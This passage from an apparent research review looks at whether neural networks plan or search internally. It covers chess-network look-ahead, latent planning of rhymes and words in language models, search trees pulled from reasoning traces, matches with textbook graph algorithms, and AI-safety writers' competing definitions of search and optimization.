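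They call a puzzle "forgotten" if an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Using filters like those in the 2024 study, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

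The network has a second output, the value head, which predicts the result of the game. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave the player to move a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. But the network didn't have this comparison when choosing, because it needs a separate forward pass for each resulting position. A textbook program that used the value head to evaluate the positions after these two moves would nearly always have picked the correct one.

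The look-ahead still seemed to work. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, the same attention weight mattered, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers were too cautious. For features of a position such as king safety, they measured how much each layer's choice of moves would change the feature on average:

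Δc = Σₘ π(m) × [c(position after m) − c(position now)]

π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c is the feature's score from Stockfish 8, an older chess program. The early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats, while the late layers put more weight on safety.

Steering a network means adding a chosen direction to its activations. Steering at layer 13 to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had missed and to miss 129 it had solved.

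This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, since random directions helped far less. It is weaker evidence that the push only uncovers an answer that look-ahead had already found, because winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, and more aggression should therefore help even where the network had found nothing. With the push, the network solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. The team doesn't know how the weights implement this caution, although in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles the solution survived until the final feed-forward calculation.

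The training objective doesn't explain the mistake either. Leela learns to match the share of visits that a tree search gives each move. When the team ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The caution probably helps the network in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it is wrong, which makes it harder to infer the network's objective from the look-ahead alone.

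### Planned words in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may settle on a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this latent planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and set two conditions for it. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to write it. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier text that prepares for it.

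In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would still write "is", so this is forward planning without backward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for look-ahead with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. They used five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The smallest two always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for the planned word were active before the model wrote the article. Setting them to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed.

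A feature for "accountant" raises the score of "an" mostly through features that choose the article, rather than directly. When the researchers held the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. This fits both conditions, but the plan reaches only one word ahead.

Rhyming couplets need longer plans. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that found such a plan in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but ended it with "habit" when the "rabbit" features were suppressed. The model therefore had two candidates available, although this doesn't show how it chose between them.

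The Qwen-3 models showed less look-ahead. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion weights then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words leading up to it changed too. But when the researchers removed the last word and steered the model to complete the line again, the new wording led to the new rhyme no more often than the original wording did. The models had planned forward to a rhyme, but had not planned backward from it by choosing earlier words that made it more likely. Their features suggest that they begin the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line as they near the end.

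The largest models had some features for specific words, such as "night", that were active a few words before that word appeared. Steering with these features in ordinary prose sometimes produced whole phrases like "in the night".

### Three tests for a plan

Nainani and colleagues use a different test for planning. A feature must promote a particular later word, and suppressing the feature must change the next word, change at least one word between the two, and remove the later word. By this test, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, improvised its answer to the "grab it" line. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

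The same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised when writing code. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which takes an extra instruction containing the number 1. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket and leave the instruction out.

The test can also give doubtful results. For a function that computes the n-th tetrahedral number, the earliest "planning" feature for a "2" in the formula was in the first layer, at the word "find". If the task is worded in the usual way, "find the n-th tetrahedral number", nothing before "find" identifies the formula, and this kind of model can't use later tokens when it processes "find". The feature may affect the answer without being a plan for it.

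Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish information a probe can decode from information the model uses. They studied couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line, even those in which probes could decode the rhyme at the line break.

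In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of this information from the rhyme word to the line break. Changing only what passes through these heads still produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples. The figures come from only five pairs of prompts, so they are rough.

The tests require different things, which partly explains why they can disagree:

| Requirement | Hanna and Ameisen | Nainani and colleagues | Ma and Rui, causal test |
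|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the representation changes the later word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The words in between must change | Yes | Yes, at least one | No |
| Those words must prepare for the later word | Yes | No | No |

The Gemma-3-27B result therefore shows something close to forward planning, but not that the model shapes the second line to suit its ending. The two couplet studies largely agree that, in Qwen, the rhyme information stays with the first line and the model retrieves it when needed.

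None of these tests requires a model to represent an option it rejects. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to read unchosen routes from a language model's activations in small artificial worlds. The probe scored 2.0%, below the 19.5% of a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion does not conclude that the model lacks such representations, since the probe may have been unable to detect them. A successful probe could also mislead, because when there are few options, knowing the chosen one can reveal the others.

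### Search written out as text

Reasoning models write long chains of text before answering, and often name candidate moves and replies in them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, collected such text from models playing four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, where players take turns filling any empty square and the first to get four in a row wins. They used another language model to turn each text into a tree of the moves it mentioned, and checked these trees against ones that people had made by hand. They analyzed 9,696 texts from 14 models whose full reasoning was available.

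The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, compared with an earlier study's estimate of four to six for people. Models that considered more first moves won more games, but after the team accounted for this, looking further ahead made no significant difference.

The trees show which moves a model considered, but not how it used them. Chen and colleagues therefore compared several rules for turning a tree into a move. Each rule scores positions by counting features such as three pieces in a row, but the rules differ in how much the later positions matter. For a position where the opponent moves next, one rule is

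V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × min V(s′)

where h(s) is the position's own score, and the minimum runs over the opponent's replies in the tree. At γ = 1 the rule uses the full tree, as a textbook game search does. At γ = 0 it ignores everything after the model's own move. An invented example shows the difference:

| Candidate | Score right after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
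| X | 3 | −2 |
| Y | 1 | 0 |

The values are 3 − 5γ for X and 1 − γ for Y, so the rule prefers X when γ is below 0.5 and Y when γ is above 0.5. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model tested. On turns where only one of the two extreme rules predicted the actual move, the rule that ignored replies was correct 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times.

This could mean only that the scoring formula fits later positions poorly, so the team also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had them choose again. Deleting the conclusion and everything about the chosen move changed the choice on 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate effects reduced this to less than 5%, and restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference. Deleting the deeper analysis of the main rejected move, which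 might contain a refutation, changed the choice on at most 2.1% of turns.

The deeper text therefore had little influence on these choices, at least in this one game. The models often made the same choice again even with the whole analysis of the chosen move deleted. Other parts of the text may have been enough, or the forward passes that produced the new answer may have done some look-ahead, which deleting text cannot rule out.

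The method also depends on seeing the model's full reasoning. *TsuGO* (2026) builds similar trees from models' reasoning about problems in the board game Go, recording when a model switches between candidates or returns to an earlier one. Some closed models provide only a summary of their reasoning. Trees built from these summaries still show candidates and changes of direction, but their sizes can't be compared with those of trees built from full reasoning.

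## Defining search by textbook algorithms

Researchers can show that a chess network uses future moves without knowing what procedure produces them, so they can't say whether it searches. One way to settle such cases is to define search by the algorithms everyone already calls search. A network then searches if its internal steps correspond to the steps of one of those algorithms.

The definition is only useful if the correspondence is strict. For breadth-first search, an experimenter would need a rule for reading a frontier and a list of visited vertices from the network's activations. Each step of the network, whether a layer, a tick or a written token, would have to change them as the program does. If an experimenter edited the activations to encode a different frontier, the network would have to continue from that one. The network may make any choice the algorithm leaves open, such as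 which neighbour to expand first. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* applies a similar standard to written steps. Its two-layer transformer counts as performing depth-first search because every vertex that gets the top score is a legal next move.

The claim that a network runs a textbook search algorithm is much easier to refute than the claim that it does "something like" search.

### What a true match predicts

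A correct match also predicts where a network will succeed and fail. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, studied a small graph neural network, in which every vertex stores some numbers and updates them using those of its neighbours. The task was to find each vertex's distance from a source along edges of different lengths. The textbook method is Bellman-Ford, a form of dynamic programming. The source starts at 0 and every other vertex at a large number, here 1,000. Each step then applies

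new d(v) = the smaller of old d(v) and the lowest value, over the neighbours u of v, of d(u) + length of the edge from u to v

The team estimated how strongly each of the network's 18,240 internal connections affects its output, and built a circuit from the ten strongest. On their own, these ten did slightly better than the whole network, and removing them raised the error from about 0.06 to over 21,000. They carry out the Bellman-Ford rule. Because the rule involves only a vertex and its neighbours, the size of the rest of the graph makes no difference, which explains why a network trained on graphs of at most six vertices also worked on graphs of up to 200.

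Because of this match, anyone who knows the algorithm can also predict the network's errors without running it. Each of the network's two layers performs one step, so it finds the shortest route among those with at most two edges. Suppose the source S has an edge of length 2 to A and one of length 5 to B, A has an edge of length 1 to B, and B has one of length 1 to C. After two steps, the network's distance for C is 6, by way of B. The shortest route goes through A and then B and has length 4, but it has three edges.

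A match was easier for He and colleagues to find because their network takes a minimum over neighbours by design, and training penalized large weights, which removes connections that the network doesn't need. But a match can be just as informative for transformers. Ye and colleagues derived a limit of 3^L edges from matrix powers, and this limit predicted which pairs of vertices their trained networks would get wrong.

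Comparing outputs is not enough to establish a match. In a second experiment, He and colleagues trained the network to report which vertices the source can reach as well, which is a job for breadth-first search. It got every test vertex right. But its circuit, now with 11 connections, was almost the same as before, and it calculated the score for "reachable" as

2.6463 − 0.2927 × (the network's internal number for the distance)

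The score is positive when the internal number is below about 9. The network was running Bellman-Ford and checking whether the result was small, which even tests on much larger graphs had not revealed. The formula suggests that the network will label a vertex unreachable if the edge to it from the source is long enough. Breadth-first search would never make this mistake because it ignores edge lengths.

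### Looking for textbook steps in Llama

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) also start from named algorithms. In *Position*, they propose a general approach to studying language models: list the algorithms that could solve a task, then look inside the model for each one. Their case study used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. The prompt described rooms connected in a tree two steps deep, and the model had to answer yes or no to whether a given path was valid.

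The team hypothesized that each layer might perform one step of a search. For each layer, they took the two rooms with the most similar activations as the layer's step. They compared this sequence of steps with every order in which breadth-first or depth-first search could go through the tree. Matching steps had to come in the right order but did not have to be in adjacent layers. Even so, the average share of matching steps was 0.18 for breadth-first search and 0.24 for depth-first search. A version of the model with 70 billion weights gave similar results.

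Other measurements showed no distinct steps either. From layer 4 on, the similarities among the rooms changed little between neighbouring layers. The last token in the prompt paid significantly more attention to rooms on the correct path in 14 layers, and to rooms on the incorrect path in three. Its attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and its focus shifted to the correct answer around layer 19. Eberle and colleagues suggest that the model uses a learned policy to move its attention gradually towards the right path, without an exhaustive search.

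The study is fairly good evidence against a search that takes one step per layer, at least on this tree, but much weaker evidence that the model doesn't search at all. Attention and similarity don't show what the answer depends on, and the comparison assumes that a search would visit the rooms in a textbook order, with a separate layer for each step.

Path-merging, described earlier, breaks this assumption. On the chain of eight edges, ideal merging adds one vertex to the set at vertex 0 in the first layer, two in the second and four in the third. A test for a frontier that grows by one step per layer would match only the first layer and classify the network as not searching, although the network reaches the far end of the chain in three layers. A test for exact doubling would also fail, because up to 31% of the merges in the trained network joined smaller sets than they could have. *Transformers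 Struggle to Learn to Search* avoided the problem by first reconstructing which information moved where, then checking for merges. That check still had to cover two ways of finding a set to merge with, because some attention steps matched labels that two sets had in common and others looked for vertices one step beyond a set's edge.

### Trained networks beside compiled ones

Researchers can build a network that runs a textbook algorithm and compare it with a trained network, instead of looking for the algorithm in the trained one. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, did this by neural compilation, which translates a program into weights without training. They used graph networks with attention, in which each vertex weights its neighbours differently. In the simplest compiled Bellman-Ford network, each vertex stores only four numbers: its distance, whether the search has reached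 it, the vertex before it on the path, and its own label.

They compiled breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, and trained networks on both and on depth-first search. Most training examples included traces, records of the algorithm's intermediate steps. The table gives average accuracy on graphs larger than those in training. On graphs of the sizes used in training, accuracy was about 99% for all three algorithms.

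| Algorithm | Trained with traces | Trained without traces |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

The networks trained on breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford gave mostly correct answers, but their internal steps didn't match the algorithms. Their attention barely resembled the compiled networks' attention at the start and then diverged further. Networks trained on traces predicted only the early steps well. Across many trained networks, Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between how often a network was right and how closely it followed the algorithm. Under the strict definition, a network that answers nearly every breadth-first problem correctly might not be searching, and the comparison doesn't show what it does instead.

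The mismatch could also come from how the algorithm is written into the weights. In the compiled breadth-first network, each vertex attends to the reached neighbour with the lowest label. A trained network could spread its attention over all the reached neighbours and choose between them later. Saldyt and Kambhampati found that a surprising amount of the computation happened in the final layers that turn the stored numbers into an answer, outside the part they compared. They also acknowledge that compiled networks cover only a small part of the possible solutions and that their sparse weights don't resemble trained ones, so a poor match with one compiled network doesn't rule out every version of the algorithm.

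Networks learn breadth-first search far better than depth-first search, which suggests a more general problem for the definition. Depth-first search has longer and more complicated traces, so Saldyt and Kambhampati tested whether that was why networks learned it badly. They made the breadth-first traces artificially long and removed most of the detail from the depth-first ones. The scores hardly changed, at 92.9% for breadth-first and 11.7% for depth-first. Their preliminary hypothesis is that training finds shallow, parallel algorithms more easily than ones that must proceed step by step. If it is right, textbook searches that expand one state at a time are poor templates for what networks learn, and the definition would tend to miss the procedures that training is most likely to produce.

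### Names that fit only part of the mechanism

A network may also match a textbook algorithm only in part, so the algorithm's name can be misleading. Brinkmann and colleagues named their account of the tree network after backward chaining, but only the climb from the goal fits that name. On longer paths, the network also relies on its register tokens and one-step look-ahead. The name therefore fits some inputs but not others, and the definition doesn't specify how many inputs a match has to cover.

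"Bidirectional search" is misleading in a different way when applied to the Sokoban network. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues both found that the network extends its plans from both ends. But a bidirectional search made of two breadth-first searches is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists, because each search eventually covers every position it can reach and the two must therefore meet.

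The Sokoban network has no such guarantee. Someone who knew only the label would expect the network to solve any solvable level given enough extra time, but extra time made no difference on the larger zigzag levels. The label describes how the plan grows, but the guarantee depends on keeping a complete record of positions.

A textbook name can also leave out an ability that a network has. The deeper transformers in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* write out a depth-first search, but inside each forward pass they check whether a neighbour leads to the goal within a fixed distance. Depth-first search may try unvisited neighbours in any order, so every move they make is still legal. An observer who read only the written steps would find a perfect match and attribute the network's good choices at forks to luck. The definition therefore classifies the written steps and the forward pass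 differently.

### Which textbook?

Whether a network counts as searching can also depend on which algorithms a field calls search. Idealized path-merging repeatedly squares a table of which vertices can reach which. This is a standard method in parallel computing, where people usually describe it as computing reachability, or the "transitive closure" of a graph, and seldom call it search.

The two fields use different methods because they measure efficiency differently. For a graph of 41 vertices, the largest size in the path-merging experiments, squaring the table once in the ordinary way takes 41³ = 68,921 multiplications. A breadth-first search from one vertex looks at each of a few dozen edges once. On a single processor, squaring is therefore an inefficient way to find one path. With a processor for every multiplication, however, all the products are ready at once, and adding them in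 pairs takes six rounds. Six squarings cover every possible distance in the graph. A transformer is closer to the parallel machine, since it updates all positions together but has few layers.

Research on transformers shows the same difference in vocabulary. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* calls its task search and says that the network searches from every vertex in parallel. Ye and colleagues call a closely related task connectivity. They call the method matrix powering and cite two papers from 1962 for it. Both networks spread information about reachable vertices over distances that grow exponentially with depth, but someone comparing them with a list of search algorithms might count only the first as search.

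The definition also has difficulty with the shortest-path network of Cohen and colleagues, who had to write its apparent method as a new program, Spectral Line Navigation. If the definition requires a known algorithm, the network may have started to qualify when they published the program, without any change to its weights.

If the definition dropped the word "known" and accepted a match with any algorithm that someone could write down, every network would match, because its weights and layers already specify exactly how to compute its output. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar for reasoning, which they think might be defined by showing that a model has learned a general algorithm that researchers can extract. A definition of search this broad would need another way to tell which algorithms are searches, and textbooks don't provide one. They list breadth-first search and A* as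 searches because the two have something in common, and that common feature would be the real definition.

### Candidates in an unfamiliar form

The features that textbook search algorithms share may also be too narrow to define search. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) note that standard search programs generate possible solutions, evaluate them and use the results to narrow the field, whereas people often do something else. They may search over constraints, which are conditions that any solution must satisfy. For example, someone planning a long trip may first settle that it involves a flight and getting to an airport, which rules out many itineraries without specifying a complete one.

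NicholasKees and janus measure this narrowing in bits. Picking one solution from 2^N possibilities takes N bits. Suppose a chess player has 32 legal moves, only four of which meet a threat of checkmate. Noticing the threat reduces the options from 32 to four, which provides three of the five bits needed to pick a move. An experimenter who looked for representations of the other 28 moves might find none, because the player never had to consider them one by one.

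A network might also search over compressed concepts. Strong chess players remember groups of pieces as single units, which helps them recall positions from real games but not random ones. A network could represent a "pin", where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one, without recording which pieces are involved or where. Its candidates would then be combinations of such concepts, and a probe trained to find particular moves or positions could miss them. NicholasKees and janus expect stronger compression to make candidates harder to recognize, because compressed data looks more like noise.

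A probe can detect the candidates a network proposes only if they are in a form the probe can read, so a negative result may mean only that the researcher guessed the wrong form. In 2024, researchers studying the Sokoban network looked for a separate value for each whole plan and missed the square-by-square competition between routes. A positive result can also mislead if the probe has detected something that merely tends to accompany the candidates.

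NicholasKees and janus also give reasons to expect transformers to learn unfamiliar procedures. Layers don't share weights, so a network that evaluated candidates at several depths would have to learn the evaluation function separately at each depth. A single forward pass is therefore poorly suited to listing and scoring many positions. The two writers had no worked-out example of learned search in a transformer at the time, so their alternatives were conjectures. They also acknowledged that transformers might just run a large collection of heuristics.

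### Measuring without naming an algorithm

When researchers don't know what form of search to look for, NicholasKees and janus suggest measuring many things at once and using the data to decide what to ask. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't require naming an algorithm. They measured how much a model's activations before it starts to answer reveal about its later choices and about correct answers it doesn't give.

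Activations contain too many numbers for a direct comparison, so the team trained a second network to summarize each block of them as one code from a fixed list. They then calculated the mutual information between pairs of codes A and B:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. This measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. If each code has two equally likely values and they always agree, the result is one bit. If they agree three times out of four, it is 0.19 bits, and if they are independent, it is zero.

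Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first tested how far ahead the model plans. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the information in the early activations about later choices fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token after the first. In a path-finding task, when the answer had two vertices between the start and the goal, the early activations contained more information about the second vertex than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backward from the goal, but note that the last step may simply be less uncertain.

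The second question was whether the model is "branch-aware", meaning that it keeps several continuations open before committing to one. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no vertices with them. For the problems the model solved, the team compared how much its early activations revealed about the correct path it hadn't written with how much they revealed about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that they revealed more about the unwritten correct path. The team tested models trained to predict one token at a time and models trained to predict several at a time.

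| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models distinguish correct paths they don't use from wrong ones. The method can detect this even if a model finds its paths in a way no textbook describes.

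The numbers are harder to interpret than those from a match with an algorithm. They depend on the second network, which determines what the codes preserve, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use them only for comparisons within one setting. They are also averages over many problems and can't show what the model did on any particular one. The team says that mutual information isn't a direct measure of planning. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information; showing that would take an intervention such as activation patching.

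Even if the model does use it, several procedures could produce these ratios. A network that marked every vertex from which the goal is reachable would mark both correct paths but not the decoy. Its activations would contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy, even though the network never treated the two correct paths as alternatives or compared them. A network that proposed both paths and chose between them could give the same result.

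## Defining search by what it does

Breadth-first search, A* and Monte Carlo tree search keep different records and visit states in different orders. Calling them all searches makes sense only if they do something in common, and a network could do the same thing in a way no textbook describes. Four writers on AI safety have tried to define it, and their definitions differ even on whether a thermostat qualifies.

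### Four definitions

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) offers a definition that stays close to textbook search. A selection process can produce any option in some space, measures how good each one it produces is, and outputs one at the end. Simulated annealing, a standard optimization algorithm, builds and measures options over many rounds before returning its final choice. A control process gets only one try. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single path, and every turn it makes changes which turns it can make next. Comparing that path with the alternatives requires imagining them.

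Selection and control can be nested. A chess program controls its game, because it can't take back a move, but it picks each move by selection.

Demski tried to state a sharp rule separating selection from control but kept finding counterexamples. Perfect feedback doesn't define selection, because gradient descent often works with imperfect feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. The best attempt was that only the end result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. But Demski considers evolution obviously a form of selection, and every step of it has consequences. Demski ended by suggesting that the two words may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

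In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth (johnswentworth) defines search by its inputs and outputs. A general-purpose search takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. An outsider checks that the search works by evaluating the plan's consequences. The definition does not specify how the search works internally.

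johnswentworth thinks people mostly search by narrowing their options with constraints first. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries looks for a free slot, then for a shop near wherever they will be at that time. This differs from the common picture of search as "babble and prune", in which a program generates complete solutions and discards the bad ones. A* doesn't fit that picture either, because it plans a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle by finding routes to places on the way, such as Sacramento. These smaller problems have the same form as the original, so a retargetable procedure, one that accepts any start and goal, can solve them by calling itself.

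Leon Lang objected in the comments that a computer asked which shops are open still has to go through its database. johnswentworth replied that listing options is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is making it small.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system, surroundings included, that moves from any of a broad set of starting states, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states. It must still do so if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to lower (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites x while the program is running, it still arrives at the same root. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, since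 moving one changes where they all come to rest.

An optimizing system doesn't have to represent a goal or compare options. A growing oak qualifies because it continues towards its full size after losing a branch. According to Flint, a feed-forward network that recognizes faces does not qualify. The definition also seems to leave out some obvious optimizers. A program that finds a function's lowest point by solving an equation has no intermediate estimate to disturb, and changing its memory partway through would usually make the answer wrong.

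In 2024, Rubi Hudson proposed a definition meant to cover everything that people could reasonably call search. It describes a process that starts with sets of options, uses its input and background knowledge to turn them into new sets, and repeats this until it settles on a single action. The options can be actions, outcomes or points in between. Hudson made the definition this broad because familiar search methods have little in common. Gradient descent keeps adjusting one option, while binary search starts with every option and discards half at each step. But Hudson also called the definition useless because it gives no guidance to someone looking for search inside a network.

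### Four simple test cases

Nobody disputes how these three devices work, so any disagreement about them comes from the definitions. A lookup table lists the best move for every position in a chess endgame with a king and rook against a king. A squaring routine works out which vertices of a graph can reach which, then picks a neighbour of the start that can reach the goal. A road map is printed with the distance between every pair of junctions. At each junction, a traveller adds the length of each road to the printed distance from its far end to the destination, and takes the road with the smallest total.

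| | Selection | General-purpose search | Optimizing system | Repeated updating of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes, with its room | Only if "on" and "off" count as options |
| Lookup table | No | Only if it covers many goals | Yes, while it plays | No |
| Squaring routine | Only in the last step | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Road map | Yes, among neighbouring junctions | Yes, on its own roads | Yes, until a road closes | Yes, one short round per junction |

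A thermostat follows a rule and never evaluates alternatives. The thermostat and its room together still return to the set temperature after someone opens a window, and turning the dial changes the target. They therefore form a retargetable optimizing system, but not a general-purpose search, because the system handles only one kind of problem and returns no plan.

The lookup table is similar while it plays. It reaches checkmate from almost any starting position despite the opponent's replies, which act as disturbances. It compares nothing, because whoever compiled it had already made the comparisons. It covers only one goal, but someone could add a column for trapping the king in a particular corner, and columns for thousands of other goals. With enough columns, the table would meet the definition of general-purpose search, because that definition concerns only inputs and outputs.

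The squaring routine fits the definition of general-purpose search more naturally, because it accepts any graph, start and goal. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on johnswentworth's post, thought the definition too loose because it seems to include matrix inversion, which finds the best fit to a set of data directly by formula. Sourbut would keep the word "search" for procedures that weigh proposals. Squaring doesn't do this, though its last step does keep some neighbours and reject others. Demski calls such a filter the most basic example of selection, but a weak one because it runs only once.

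Squaring can repair some omissions from the table but never a false addition. Take a chain of eight one-way edges, 0→1→2→…→8, and suppose we erase the entry recording that 0 reaches 2 after the first squaring. The next squaring restores it by way of 1, and the full table is complete one round late. If we instead add a false entry recording that 8 reaches 0, the chain becomes a loop. Squaring never removes an entry, so the table eventually shows every vertex reaching every other.

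The road map is the clearest case of selection in the table, since the traveller scores several candidates and takes the best. But whoever made the map has already done most of the work. johnswentworth regards storing the answers to common subproblems as a way to speed up a search, but when every answer is stored, little search remains.

The map can fail when a road closes. Suppose junction P is 1 mile from Q and 2 miles from R, and the destination T is also 1 mile from Q and 2 miles from R. If the road from Q to T closes, a traveller at Q has to go back to P. The printed distances to T haven't changed, so from P the route still appears to be 1 + 1 = 2 miles through Q and 2 + 2 = 4 miles through R. The traveller returns to Q and keeps going back and forth forever. A breadth-first search run on the current roads would go through R.

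### Looking for the parts

Hudson suggests that researchers might have more success looking for the substeps of search than for search as a whole. The substeps include generating options, evaluating them, comparing them without scoring each one, modifying them, merging several into fewer, splitting one into several, and eliminating some. Each substep is more tightly defined than search itself, and a researcher who found one could look for others connected to it.

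In the Sokoban network, the encoder generates pieces of route, a winner-takes-all mechanism compares them, and negative activation spreading back from obstacles eliminates some. Researchers could track the order in which these parts appear during training without having to decide when the network began to search.

Hudson points out that the labels can be ambiguous, because merging two options has the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other. Path-merging has a similar problem. When vertex 0 holds the set 0–2 and copies in the set 2–4, an observer could say that two sets were merged or that one was modified. Vertex 2 keeps its own set, so no set is eliminated. The numbers in the network are the same under either description, but someone who thinks of the sets as competing options may wrongly expect them to compete.

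Hudson thinks that finding a substep such as evaluating would be strong evidence of search. This seems too generous, because an ordinary image classifier scores each possible label and outputs the highest-scoring one, which amounts to evaluating and selecting, yet few people would call it a search. The substeps have to work together, so that the result of one round determines which options the network considers in the next. Hudson is not very hopeful about the approach either, and presents it as a way to make the problem easier.

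### The five mechanisms side by side

The table below compares the networks on the main ingredients of the four definitions. A process counts as selection if it has several candidates and scores them. Elimination is one of Hudson's substeps, and retargetability comes from johnswentworth and Flint. The last column covers what happens when a network runs for longer with the same weights, because a process that keeps improving its options should usually benefit from extra time. An asterisk marks a cell that no experiment has settled.

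| | Several candidates at once | Scoring | Elimination | Retargetable by changing the goal | More computation gives better answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model | Fragments, on long paths | Only in the fallback | Only in the fallback | Yes, to another leaf | Unknown* |
| Path-merging | Sets of places, not separate routes | None found* | Not in the sets; unknown at the end* | Yes, to another vertex | Unknown* |
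| Embedding distance | Yes, the next edges | Probably* | Perhaps of the way back* | Yes, to another vertex | Unknown* |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes, by strength and not by length | Yes | Yes, to other squares; other kinds of goal unknown* | Yes, up to a limit |
| Chess look-ahead | Yes, in some puzzles | Moves, yes; lines of play, unknown* | Unknown* | Unknown* | Usually, from layer to layer |

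**Candidates.** In the tree model, the stretches of path at the register tokens come closest to being candidates, but they are only fragments, and the network relies on them only when the goal is far away.

In the path-merging network, the set at the start vertex covers every branch but records only which vertices are reachable. It doesn't separate the routes, so it doesn't represent each branch as a candidate. To choose a next step, the network also needs information about which neighbour leads to the goal. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* traced merges along the correct path, which doesn't show whether the last layer compares the neighbours.

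There is better evidence of candidates in the shortest-path network. In its four-head version, the head that follows the current vertex gave edges at that vertex an average attention of 0.75 and other edges 0.03, where 1 is the highest attention in each problem. Cohen and colleagues also found that when several paths are equally short, the network gives one of them more than half of the probability and divides most of the rest among the others, so several routes are still available at the output.

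The answer for chess is a qualified yes because the evidence for two lines in the same forward pass comes mainly from Cruz's 609 puzzles, where both lines were about equally good. In most of the other look-ahead experiments, the researchers followed only one line.

The tree model scores options only in its fallback, which does not use the goal. Path-merging appears not to score options, but this is uncertain because the analysis set aside attention steps that didn't fit the path-merging account, and one of those steps may have scored the options.

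Spectral Line Navigation, the program that Cohen and colleagues wrote to imitate their network, explicitly computes the embedding-distance score. The evidence that the network computes the same score is only correlational.

The Sokoban cell is contested because of what the score measures. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a Q function, which estimates how good it is to take a given action in a given state, but the activations don't reflect the penalty for each step. The table lists this as scoring because the activations determine which route is chosen, and researchers could change the outcome by changing the activations. Anyone who thinks a score must estimate the quality of the whole route would not count this as scoring.

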